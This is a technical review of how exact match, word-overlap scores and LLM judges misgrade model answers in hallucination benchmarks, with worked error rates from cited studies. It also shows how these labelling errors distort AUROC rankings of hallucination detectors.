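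Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found both outcomes in real data when comparing two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, the true error rate was 23.4% for Gemma 3 and 28.2% for Qwen. The measured rates were 30.1% and 17.4% with Mistral Large as the judge, and 33.3% and 21.8% with Gemma 4 31B, so both judges reversed the order. Both rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's right answers but only 1–3% of Qwen's. On the law questions, Mistral Large understated both models' error rates by 39 points, yet the measured gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly the true gap of 2.6, which Fiedler attributes to coincidence.

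These judges had a much harder task than a match function does. They saw each model's reasoning without its final answer or an answer key, and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A right answer with flawed reasoning could therefore count as a false mismatch. Judges that compare a response with a reference answer should make fewer mistakes. The biology result therefore shows that a reversal can happen in practice, but it is weak evidence of how often one happens in hallucination tests.

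### Why the rates differ between models

Length is the clearest reason. ROUGE-L F1 falls with every extra word, so a match function based on it can have b near zero for a model that answers "Paris" and near 100% for one that explains its answer. With token recall, length instead raises a, because a long wrong response is more likely to include the words of the reference.

Models also differ in which questions they get right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, on answers to mathematical problems. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on one of the harder datasets. The share of right answers rejected rose as the answering models became stronger. The paper attributes this to complex problems, which the rules handle badly and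 only the stronger models solve. A model can therefore raise its b by getting more questions right. The study used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after checking a sample against human judgements. Its percentages apply to mathematics, but the same effect seems likely for factual questions if the hardest ones have answers that are long or can be worded in many valid ways.

Hedging can shift either rate, depending on how the study treats refusals. Suppose a model gives a wrong date but adds that it isn't sure, and the judge classifies the response as a refusal. If refusals have a loss of 0, this has the same effect as a false match. If refusals count as hallucinations, classifying a hedged right answer as a refusal has the same effect as a false mismatch. In both cases, a cautious model is more exposed to these errors than a model that doesn't hedge. Lee and colleagues say that length and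 style could also change a judge's error rates, and that this would invalidate a correction that takes a and b from one set of responses and applies them to another.

Prompt wording may have a similar effect even when the models stay the same. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six kinds of prompt, and had an automatic scorer flag responses that made unsupported claims about them. The false-positive rate, which corresponds to b, ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) for one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) for another. These samples are small, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates across the prompts.

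A larger comparison in the same paper, which scored 300 model-question pairs under several follow-up prompts, is more convincing. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt that expressed certainty in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. According to a second language model, used as the reference rater, the difference was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Relative to the reference rater, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), although no person checked the reference labels.

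### Why an agreement figure cannot give the bias

Researchers often validate a match function by reporting how often it agrees with human raters. The share of responses on which they disagree is

ea + (1 − e)b

while the bias is

(1 − e)b − ea

The disagreement rate is the share of responses that are false mismatches plus the share that are false matches. The bias in the measured error rate is the first share minus the second. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for example, an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of responses to questions with a single answer. If all the disagreements were false mismatches, the measured error rate on that sample was 2 points too high. If they were all false matches, it was 2 points too low. A 2-point error matters little for a model with an error rate of 40%, but a great deal for one with an error rate of 3%.

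A match function can agree closely with raters without being able to detect errors. If 2% of responses are wrong, a rule that accepts everything agrees with the raters 98% of the time, but its J is 0. Agreement also changes with the true error rate, and higher agreement can come with a larger bias. When a is 10% and b is 5%, agreement is 94.75% and the bias is 4.25 points for a model with a true error rate of 5%, while agreement is 93% and the bias is −1 point for a model with a true rate of 40%. In Crayton's data, the scorer agreed with the reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample of 288 responses, but it wrongly flagged 18 and missed 4, so it overstated the rate of unsupported claims by 4.9 points. On 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, agreement was 80%, but the 52 false alarms and 58 misses nearly cancelled, so the measured rate was only 1.1 points too low.

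F1 and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, also combine a and b into one number, and both depend on the mix of right and wrong responses. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, because neither depends on that mix. In their simulations of three judges and five models, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

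But J doesn't give the bias either. The same J can come from many combinations of a and b, and a researcher needs both values to solve the identity for e. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a safety rule. They prefer Judge A because its J is 0.61, while Judge B's is 0.49. But from their counts, the measured violation rate is 19.6% with Judge A and 11.6% with Judge B, which is much closer to the true 8.3%. Judge A preserves more of the gap between two models, but its higher measured rates also vary more from sample to sample. For two models with true rates near 8.3%, these effects almost cancel, and Judge A needs only about 2% fewer questions than Judge B to tell the models apart.

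## Human-labelled samples: how often match functions are wrong

Researchers estimate the false match rate a and the false mismatch rate b by having people and the match function grade the same sample of responses, treating the people's verdicts as correct.

These samples are small because people have to read every response. *The Illusion of Progress* used 200 responses with three raters each, and Santilli and colleagues used 450 with four. Most studies report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Studies differ in how they name the errors. A right response marked as wrong is a "false negative" in a study that counts right answers and a "false positive" in one that looks for hallucinations, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing published rates.

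### A legal example worked in full

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law that members of the public had sent to a government petition portal. The National Fire Agency's replies served as reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each response with the official reply and marked it right or wrong. To check this judge, two of the researchers independently rated responses that GPT-4o itself had written, using the official replies and the relevant laws. The kappa between the two raters was 0.88.

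| | Raters: right | Raters: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The true error rate e is the total of the "Raters: wrong" column, 28.0%. The measured error rate ẽ is the total of the "Judge: wrong" row, 37.9%. The two error rates of the judge are

a = 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2%

b = 10.8 / 72.0 = 15.0%

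The identity from the previous section gives the same measured rate: 0.280 × 0.968 + 0.720 × 0.150 = 0.379. The judge agreed with the raters on 88.3% of responses, yet it overstated the error rate by 9.9 points, or about a third. Among the responses it rejected, 28% were right. The break-even point b / (a + b) is a true error rate of 82%, so a judge with these values of a and b would overstate the error rate of almost any model worth testing.

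Although GPT-4o was grading its own responses, it was stricter than the human labellers. In many of the false mismatches, the official reply was short and the response gave more specific details. In others, the response was consistent with the reply but less specific. The few false matches were generic responses that left out something essential, such as the Ministry of National Defense. The judge's instructions probably explain part of the strictness. The judge had to decide whether a response was both correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so a true but brief response could fail.

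### Exact match and word overlap

Researchers knew about false mismatches before they used language models as judges. Kamalloo and colleagues graded answers by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) and showed that matching words against a reference list understates a model's accuracy, because the list omits many right answers. That year, Wang and colleagues released EVOUNA, a set of answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, each labelled by whether it agrees with the references. Later studies use it to test match functions.

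Recent models still fail exact match for the same reason. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues collected answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B to questions from three datasets. Two annotators labelled the test answers, and a third resolved their disagreements. Excluding refusals and a few unsettled answers, 115 answers were right and 26 were wrong. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected 48 of the right ones, so b was 42%. The measured error rate was 52.5%, against a true rate of 18.4%. Containment, which looks for the reference anywhere in the response, rejected 19 right answers and accepted 2 wrong ones, for a measured rate of 30.5%. The rejected answers included paraphrases and right answers missing from the reference list, and in some cases the reference was partly wrong.

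For word-overlap scores, the direction of the error depends on the threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* tested ROUGE-L with the common threshold of 0.3 on responses by Mistral 7B to Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. It reports a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957. Precision is the share of rejected responses that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong responses that the rule rejects, which equals 1 − a. ROUGE-L therefore rejected nearly all the wrong responses, but about 60% of the responses it rejected were right. One passage of the paper describes the opposite result, high precision and many missed hallucinations, but the abstract agrees with the table.

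The paper gives no counts, but its figures fit a sample of 70 wrong and 130 right responses if its "agreement" column is Cohen's kappa. On these counts, ROUGE-L accepted 3 of the 70 wrong responses (*a* = 4%) and rejected 100 of the 130 right ones (*b* = 77%). The LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, also accepted 3 wrong responses but rejected only 24 right ones (*b* = 18%).

Neither value of b applies to ordinary responses, because the researchers chose the 200 responses to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. In each disagreement one of the two must be wrong, so the sample contains more errors than usual. The raters usually sided with the judge.

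A much lower threshold produces the opposite error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the same 300 questions to three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 responses and judged 401 wrong. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the 900, with a kappa of 0.81. For each model, the researchers found the ROUGE-L threshold that agreed best with the first annotator on two thirds of the responses and applied it to the remaining third, repeating this until they had covered every response. The best thresholds were far below 0.3, averaging 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, whose answers were longer.

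Even with these thresholds, ROUGE-L accepted 49% of the wrong responses and rejected 13% of the right ones. Lowering the threshold to accept long right answers also lets in long wrong ones, because a few shared words are then enough to pass. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, did no better overall, with an a of 31% and a b of 29%.

Almost all the errors made by an entailment classifier with a threshold of 0.5 were false mismatches. It rejected 94% of the correct responses (b) and accepted 1.5% of the wrong ones (a). The classifier tested whether the reference entails the response, and a reference such as "Mark Twain" cannot entail a sentence that adds anything to it. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, which gave the best agreement with the annotator, reduced b to 37% but raised a to 30%.

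### LLM judges that see the reference

LLM judges make fewer mistakes than word-based rules, but they too are usually more likely to reject a right response than to accept a wrong one. To compare nine graders, Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers from EVOUNA and had two annotators label 400 of them. The annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. A third annotator resolved disagreements. Of the 400 answers, 272 were right, 112 were wrong, and 16 were refusals or impossible to settle. Because the 400 included every answer on which the researchers' own grader, FactForm, disagreed with any of the three LLM judges, the researchers weighted the results to represent all 998.

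| Grader | Mean score on wrong answers | Mean shortfall from 1 on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM (trained classifier) | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS (trained classifier) | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
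| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

For a grader that returns only 0 or 1, the two columns are a and b. For the others, the columns are averages of partial scores, and a and b would depend on the threshold. Exact match did much worse than in the pilot, with a b of 82%, probably because several systems in EVOUNA answer in full sentences. Only the two trained classifiers made mostly lenient errors. The judge that chose between correct and incorrect accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 19.8% of right ones.

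Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, ran a larger check with GPT-5 mini as the judge, which they used because they needed labels to train a hallucination detector. They couldn't have people label enough of their own models' responses, so they tested the judge on 2,000 human-labelled samples from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-5 mini first compared each answer with the reference. If it rejected an answer, it judged the answer again using only its own knowledge, and the researchers discarded the answer if this second verdict was "correct". This left 1,853 answers.

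| | Human label: right | Human label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 897 | 4 |
| Judge: wrong | 83 | 869 |

GPT-5 mini accepted 4 of the 873 wrong answers (0.46%) and rejected 83 of the 980 right ones (8.5%). The right answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete.

The 8.5% may understate how often the comparison with the reference rejects right answers, because all 147 discarded answers had failed that comparison. b would be 20.4% (230 of 1,127 right answers) if people had labelled all 147 as right, and would stay at 8.5% if they had labelled them all as wrong. A researcher who uses GPT-5 mini with a single comparison and discards nothing can therefore expect a b between these values on similar answers.

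All four judges that returned a yes-or-no verdict had higher false mismatch rates (8% to 20%) than false match rates (0.5% to 4%). These ranges include the conflict-heavy sample in *The Illusion of Progress*.

### Agreement with the reference or with the facts

Some of the judges' strictness comes from their instructions. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria for marking a response as a hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, a response is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answers do not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference answers, or a specific claim that is false.

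The criteria give the same verdict in three of the four cases below. The question is who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, the reference is "Mark Twain", and a 1 means "hallucination".

| Response | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Mark Twain" | 0 | 0 |
| "Charles Dickens" | 1 | 1 |
| "Mark Twain, who was born in Ohio" (false detail) | 1 | 1 |
| "Mark Twain, who was born in Missouri" (true detail) | 1 | 0 |

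A benchmark's one-word reference can't support the claim about Missouri, so a judge that applies the first criterion rejects a true response. The problem grows as models add more unrequested detail.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges the same 900 responses and changed only the prompt. One prompt (the "reference prompt") asked whether a response agreed with the reference. Another (the "factual prompt") distinguished details missing from the reference from details that contradicted it. The annotator had labelled the responses for factual correctness, checking the references first and then outside sources if the references didn't settle the matter.

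The table combines the responses of all three models. Its rates follow from the error counts in the paper. The true error rate is 44.6% in every row.

| Judge | Reference prompt: a | b | ẽ | Factual prompt: a | b | ẽ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 76.4% | 86.4% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 16.5% | 11.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.5% | 34.5% | 58.1% | 22.4% | 13.0% | 41.8% |
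| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.7% | 16.8% | 49.1% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.2% | 36.3% | 57.9% | 33.9% | 10.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 55.7% | 70.1% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.9% | 43.3% | 56.6% | 64.8% | 5.2% | 18.6% |

With the reference prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the right responses. On Mistral's answers, it rejected 144 of the 147 right ones and all of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (J = 1 − a − b = 0.02). With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected only 17% of right responses. These were the two most capable judges in the study, so a judge's general ability doesn't predict how literally it will interpret an instruction to compare with the reference.

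The factual prompt was also more structured than the reference prompt, which could also explain why it did better. To check this, the researchers tested a structured version of the reference prompt and a short version of the factual one with GPT-5 mini. The added structure brought no detectable improvement, and the shorter factual prompt did no worse than the original. In another experiment, they removed the extra details from responses and graded them again with the reference prompt. The share of correct responses rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so extra detail accounted for more than half of the false mismatches in that experiment.

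The factual prompt also raised a for every judge. GPT-5 mini accepted 15 wrong responses with the reference prompt and 66 with the factual one. This is probably because a judge that rejects every unsupported detail catches false ones without having to know they are false, whereas the factual prompt requires it to tell true details from false ones by itself. GPT-5 mini still made fewer mistakes overall with the factual prompt, 124 compared with 270.

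GPT-5 mini's measured rate of 43.7% is close to the true rate of 44.6% mainly because the 58 false mismatches and 66 false matches nearly cancel. The two kinds of error would not balance this closely for a more accurate model.

The smallest judges performed badly with the factual prompt. Llama-3-8B accepted almost two thirds of the wrong responses and ranked the three models in reverse order. It measured error rates of 22.3% for Gemma, 20.7% for Llama and 12.7% for Mistral, when the true rates were 38.0%, 44.7% and 51.0%. All seven judges had passed a test of the same rules on simple made-up cases, so a judge can pass such a test and still fail on real responses. A longer version of the factual prompt, with more explicit steps, did not consistently improve on the original for any type of judge.

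Whether the reference prompt is wrong depends on the purpose of the test. A summary shouldn't contain facts that the source document lacks, even true ones, so for that task a judge should reject the claim about Missouri. A high b in the table means the judge applied a different criterion from the annotator, and b would probably be much lower if the annotator had labelled the same responses for reference faithfulness. But papers that test hallucination detectors on trivia questions usually present their labels as measuring whether answers are true, and for that purpose b is the relevant figure.

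### Incomplete and outdated references

A judge can apply the right criterion and still be wrong if the reference list is incomplete. To measure how often this happens in EVOUNA, whose labels record agreement with the references, Feng and colleagues had annotators judge whether sampled answers were factually right. By their weighted estimate, about 30% of the sampled answers labelled wrong are factually right, and about 4% of those labelled right are factually wrong. If these shares held for a system with 300 of 1,000 answers labelled wrong, about 210 of the 300 would really be wrong, along with 28 of the other 700, so the true error rate would be about 24% instead of 30%.

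Some references are out of date, and in one case from the paper this led the correct-or-incorrect judge to give a score of 0 to an answer that was correct by current facts. References that lack some correct answers seem to be a more common problem, so a response that doesn't match a reference is often right, though one that does match is rarely wrong. In the 624 answers that the researchers used for development, the same type of judge wrongly rejected 66 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 5.

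Giving the judge outside evidence corrects some of these errors. The development data included 26 answers that EVOUNA had marked wrong but the annotators judged right. LLM judges given only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, where a perfect grader would give 1. Judges also given retrieved facts gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. On the 998 new answers, FactForm, which uses such evidence, scored right answers 0.082 too low on average, about half the shortfall of the best LLM judge without evidence. But it gave wrong answers higher scores than the correct-or-incorrect judge did, averaging 0.073 compared with 0.027.

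The second verdicts in Fujikawa and Sato's procedure give a rough idea of how many responses the references leave in dispute. GPT-5 mini rejected a response against the reference and then accepted it from its own knowledge in only about 3% of cases on TriviaQA, but in between 18% and 25% on SQuAD. SQuAD's questions were written about particular passages, which the models in this study didn't see, so a question may have several reasonable answers without its passage.

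How researchers treat these disputed responses can change the measured hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. For Llama-3.3-70B on SQuAD, the researchers generated 5,500 test responses and discarded 1,386. They labelled 1,826 of the remaining 4,114 as hallucinations, a rate of 44%. If they had kept the discarded responses, the rate would have been 58% using the first verdict or 33% using the second. No person checked these responses, and GPT-5 mini's own knowledge can be wrong, so there is no way to tell from the data which rate is closest to the truth.

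### How far the rates carry over

The same judge can have very different error rates in different tests. GPT-5 mini rejected 8.5% of right answers in Fujikawa and Sato's check and 51.1% in Valjakka and colleagues' study with the reference prompt. The two studies used different prompts and answers, and one of them discarded disputed cases. If a paper uses its own prompt, a published agreement figure for its judge is little evidence of the paper's a and b.

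The rates also vary between models that answer the same questions. With the factual prompt, GPT-5 mini rejected 5.9% of Gemma's right responses, 9.0% of Llama's and 21.8% of Mistral's. Its measured rates were 34.7% for Gemma and 53.7% for Mistral, a gap of 19 points, while the true gap was 13. All three models are small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how accurately the judge would grade a model that is rarely wrong and explains its answers at length.

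The samples are also limited in subject matter. Most of the labelled responses answer short factual questions in English, though the legal sample is an exception. References can be much less reliable in a technical field, as they were in the SQL benchmark that Liu and colleagues examined.

Many samples are also too small to estimate a. Only wrong responses can be used to estimate it, and Feng and colleagues' pilot had 26 wrong responses. Exact match accepted none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for a still extends to about 13%. For a model with a true error rate of 3%, a sample of 200 responses contains about six wrong ones. Some researchers set a match threshold by checking around 100 responses, which would include about three wrong ones at that error rate.

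Finally, raters make mistakes, which matter most when wrong responses are rare. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, the match function is perfect, and the raters mislabel 3% of responses at random. On average, they mark 48.5 of the wrong responses and 28.5 of the right ones as wrong. The match function correctly accepts the mislabelled right responses, but they count as false matches. Its apparent a is 28.5 / 77, or 37%, although its true a is zero.

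Error rates of this size are plausible for a single rater. In Feng and colleagues' study of EVOUNA, the two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers (kappa 0.74). Valjakka and colleagues used one annotator's labels as the standard for all 900 responses and did not resolve disagreements with the second annotator. More raters per response make careless errors less likely to affect the final label.

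However, extra raters don't help when the instructions differ. Under Valjakka and colleagues' instructions, "Mark Twain, who was born in Ohio" is a hallucination, because any specific false claim counts. Feng and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it failed to answer the question or contained a material error. Their annotators would probably have accepted the Twain answer, because the question wasn't about his birthplace.

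## Re-scored comparisons: how match errors change the ranking of hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector is meant to identify a model's wrong responses without access to the reference answers. It gives each response a suspicion score, for example based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. To test a detector, researchers use a match function to label each response as right or wrong. They then calculate the detector's AUROC, which is how often a wrong response gets a higher suspicion score than a right one (0.5 for random guessing).

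Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad or a bad one look good. Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*. Most of the papers report AUROC. An automatic method supplied the labels in 61 of them, and only 14 of those 61 checked the method against human judgements.

Researchers can measure the effect of match errors by keeping the responses and suspicion scores fixed and changing only the labels. Any change in AUROC then comes from the match function.

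### Errors unrelated to the suspicion score

Santilli and colleagues first worked out what happens if the match function's mistakes have nothing to do with the suspicion scores. In that case, the right responses that it rejects have the same spread of scores as the right responses that it accepts, and the same holds for wrong responses. Let π be the share of accepted responses that are really right, and ν the share of rejected responses that are really wrong. The measured AUROC compares a random rejected response with a random accepted one, and there are four kinds of pair:

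| Rejected response is really | Accepted response is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the rejected one has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | νπ | AUROC |
| right | right | (1 − ν)π | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | ν(1 − π) | 0.5 |
| right | wrong | (1 − ν)(1 − π) | 1 − AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the measured AUROC, which simplifies to

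measured AUROC − 0.5 = (π + ν − 1)(AUROC − 0.5)

Match errors shrink each detector's lead over guessing by the same factor, J × e(1 − e) / [ẽ(1 − ẽ)], which depends on the model's error rate as well as on the match function. The table shows two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75, again with a false match rate of 10% and a false mismatch rate of 5%.

| True error rate | π | ν | Factor | Measured AUROC (true 0.85) | Measured AUROC (true 0.75) |
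|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

About half of the rejected responses from the model with the 5% error rate are actually correct, and no detector can separate those from the accepted ones. The same detector therefore looks much worse on the more accurate model.

In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case, but their appendix correctly describes it as biased toward 0.5. With more responses, the first detector's measured AUROC on the accurate model approaches 0.67, not 0.85. The detectors keep their order as long as π + ν is greater than 1, but the order is harder to establish because the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05.

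Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

Here the factor is 1 − 2p. This agrees with the result above when half of the responses are wrong, but it understates the effect of random flips when few are. With 10% random flips and a true error rate of 5%, the result above gives a factor of 0.32, while 1 − 2p gives 0.8.

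### Errors that follow the suspicion score

The ranking of the detectors can change if the match function's mistakes depend on something that also affects the suspicion score. In the invented example below, the match function accepts the two short right responses but rejects the two long right ones and all four wrong responses. One detector counts words, and the other is a better detector that doesn't depend on length.

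| Words (length detector's score) | Better detector's score | Really | Match function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | right | accepts |
| 3 | 5 | right | accepts |
| 20 | 1 | right | rejects |
| 25 | 3 | right | rejects |
| 4 | 4 | wrong | rejects |
| 5 | 6 | wrong | rejects |
| 22 | 7 | wrong | rejects |
| 30 | 8 | wrong | rejects |

With the true labels, the better detector ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94, and the length detector ranks 11 correctly, for 0.69. With the match function's labels, every rejected response is longer than every accepted one, so the length detector scores 1.00 while the better detector falls to 0.67. If the match function had instead rejected two correct responses at random, the better detector would still have scored higher on average, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.63 for length.

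The measured AUROC is generally too high if the match function tends to reject correct responses with high suspicion scores or accept wrong ones with low scores. The opposite pattern makes it too low. Santilli and colleagues call this correlation between match errors and suspicion scores mutual bias. The detector doesn't use the match function's outputs, so the correlation has to come from the question or the response. Length is one possible cause. Rare words are another, because models tend to assign them low probability and they are less likely to appear in the reference.

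### Response length in real comparisons

To test for mutual bias, Santilli and colleagues asked four small open models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) questions from four datasets. They scored the responses with eight detectors and labelled them with seven match functions. The ranking of the detectors changed with the match function.

Two baselines ranked responses by length alone, using the number of tokens or characters as the suspicion score. They competed well with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from an LLM judge or AlignScore, the trained classifier.

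Negative sequence probability, a common detector, multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its response and flags the response if the product is low. Each probability is below 1, so the product falls as the response gets longer. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length, so it can label long, correct responses as hallucinations, and the detector gets credit for flagging them. Perplexity averages over tokens instead of multiplying, which removes this direct dependence on length.

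The three match functions that agreed best with human raters (the LLM judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) also ranked the detectors more similarly. This supports their use, although shared mistakes could also produce similar rankings. The researchers used their human labels to check the match functions, not to re-score the detectors.

### Re-scoring with an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* reports AUROCs under two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L and one from its LLM judge. The table gives its results for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions in two settings. In one, the prompt contained only the question and an instruction to be brief. In the other, it also contained five sample questions with short answers.

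| Detector | ROUGE-L, no samples | Judge, no samples | ROUGE-L, five samples | Judge, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.879 | 0.664 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.789 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.632 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.734 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.727 | 0.619 |
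| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.737 | 0.663 |

Semantic entropy samples several responses, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are calculated from the model's internal activations. With no examples in the prompt, response length ranks first under ROUGE-L, ahead of all six detectors, and semantic entropy ranks fifth. When the judge's labels replace ROUGE-L's, semantic entropy ranks first and length ranks fifth.

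The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. This percentage divides the difference of 0.268 by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a drop, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing would score. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

In the paper's main results, which cover six detectors, two models and three datasets, the AUROC rose in 8 of the 36 cases when the judge replaced ROUGE. Seven of the eight were for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy and from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity. The claim that ROUGE exaggerates the performance of detectors therefore holds much better for Mistral than for Llama.

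Mistral's wordiness probably explains the difference. Without samples, ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's responses on Natural Questions, while the judge accepted 39.0%. For Llama, the figures were 24.2% and 43.2%. The few Mistral responses that passed ROUGE-L must have been mostly short, so a detector could predict the labels well from response length.

Sample answers reduce this effect by encouraging short responses. With five sample answers, ROUGE-L accepted 20.9% of Mistral's responses, and the drop in perplexity's AUROC on re-scoring shrank from 0.268 to 0.172. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC over the three datasets was 0.783 under one set of labels and 0.784 under the other. But for length-normalised entropy on Mistral, the AUROC gap between the two sets of labels grew from 0.073 to 0.108.

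### The repetition experiment

*The Illusion of Progress* also tested the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's responses, which adds words but no new claims. On Natural Questions, the AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and to 0.964 with four.

The likely reason is that repetition makes the labels depend almost entirely on length. If the reference is "Mark Twain", the response "It was Mark Twain" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.67 and passes, but five copies of it have an F1 of 0.18 and fail. Five copies of the bare "Mark Twain" still pass, with an F1 of 0.33. After four repetitions, very few correct responses can pass unless the original was about as short as the reference.

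The paper doesn't name the detector in this experiment. The starting values on Natural Questions and TriviaQA match those for perplexity. On SQuAD, however, the starting value is 0.842, while perplexity scores 0.516 in the main results, so the SQuAD figures are hard to interpret.

Perplexity's high score for Mistral is puzzling. In the paper, Mistral's perplexity was lower for longer responses (correlation −0.42), which should have lowered the detector's score under ROUGE-L. One possible explanation is that the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC was below 0.5, since no AUROC in the paper is lower than that. Eigenscore is a clearer case of mutual bias. Its correlation with length was 0.89 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama, and it lost much of its advantage under the judge for both models.

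Length can also be a genuine sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong responses tend to be longer, even when the judge labels them. With five samples in the prompt, the average length of several responses to the same question had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Santilli and colleagues found length much less useful when a judge labeled the responses, perhaps because they asked for one brief sentence, which made length vary less.

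Some of this remaining signal may come from the judge's mistakes. With the reference prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested, a judge often rejects correct responses for including extra details, so its labels would also favour detectors that track length.

### Re-scoring with human labels

Ilia and Aziz compared automatic labels with human ones. They asked four small Llama and Qwen models 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. Human annotators labelled every response. The researchers then ranked seven detectors by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with labels from many match functions, including exact match, word overlap, embeddings and LLM judges.

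They sorted the match functions by how well they reproduced the human labels: good (F1 above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad (below 0.3). The table averages their results over the 12 combinations of model and question set. The medium column for the best detector covers 11, because one combination had no medium match function.

| | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the detector that is best by human labels | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
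| Average rank of the detector that is worst by human labels | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

With bad match functions, the best detector ranked slightly below the worst one on average. Random ordering would give both an average rank of 4. The effect varied widely between combinations of model and question type. For Llama 8B on ambiguous questions, the best detector fell to an average rank of 6.4 with bad match functions. For Llama 3B on unambiguous questions, it stayed at 1.2. A match function's F1 is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will rank detectors correctly.

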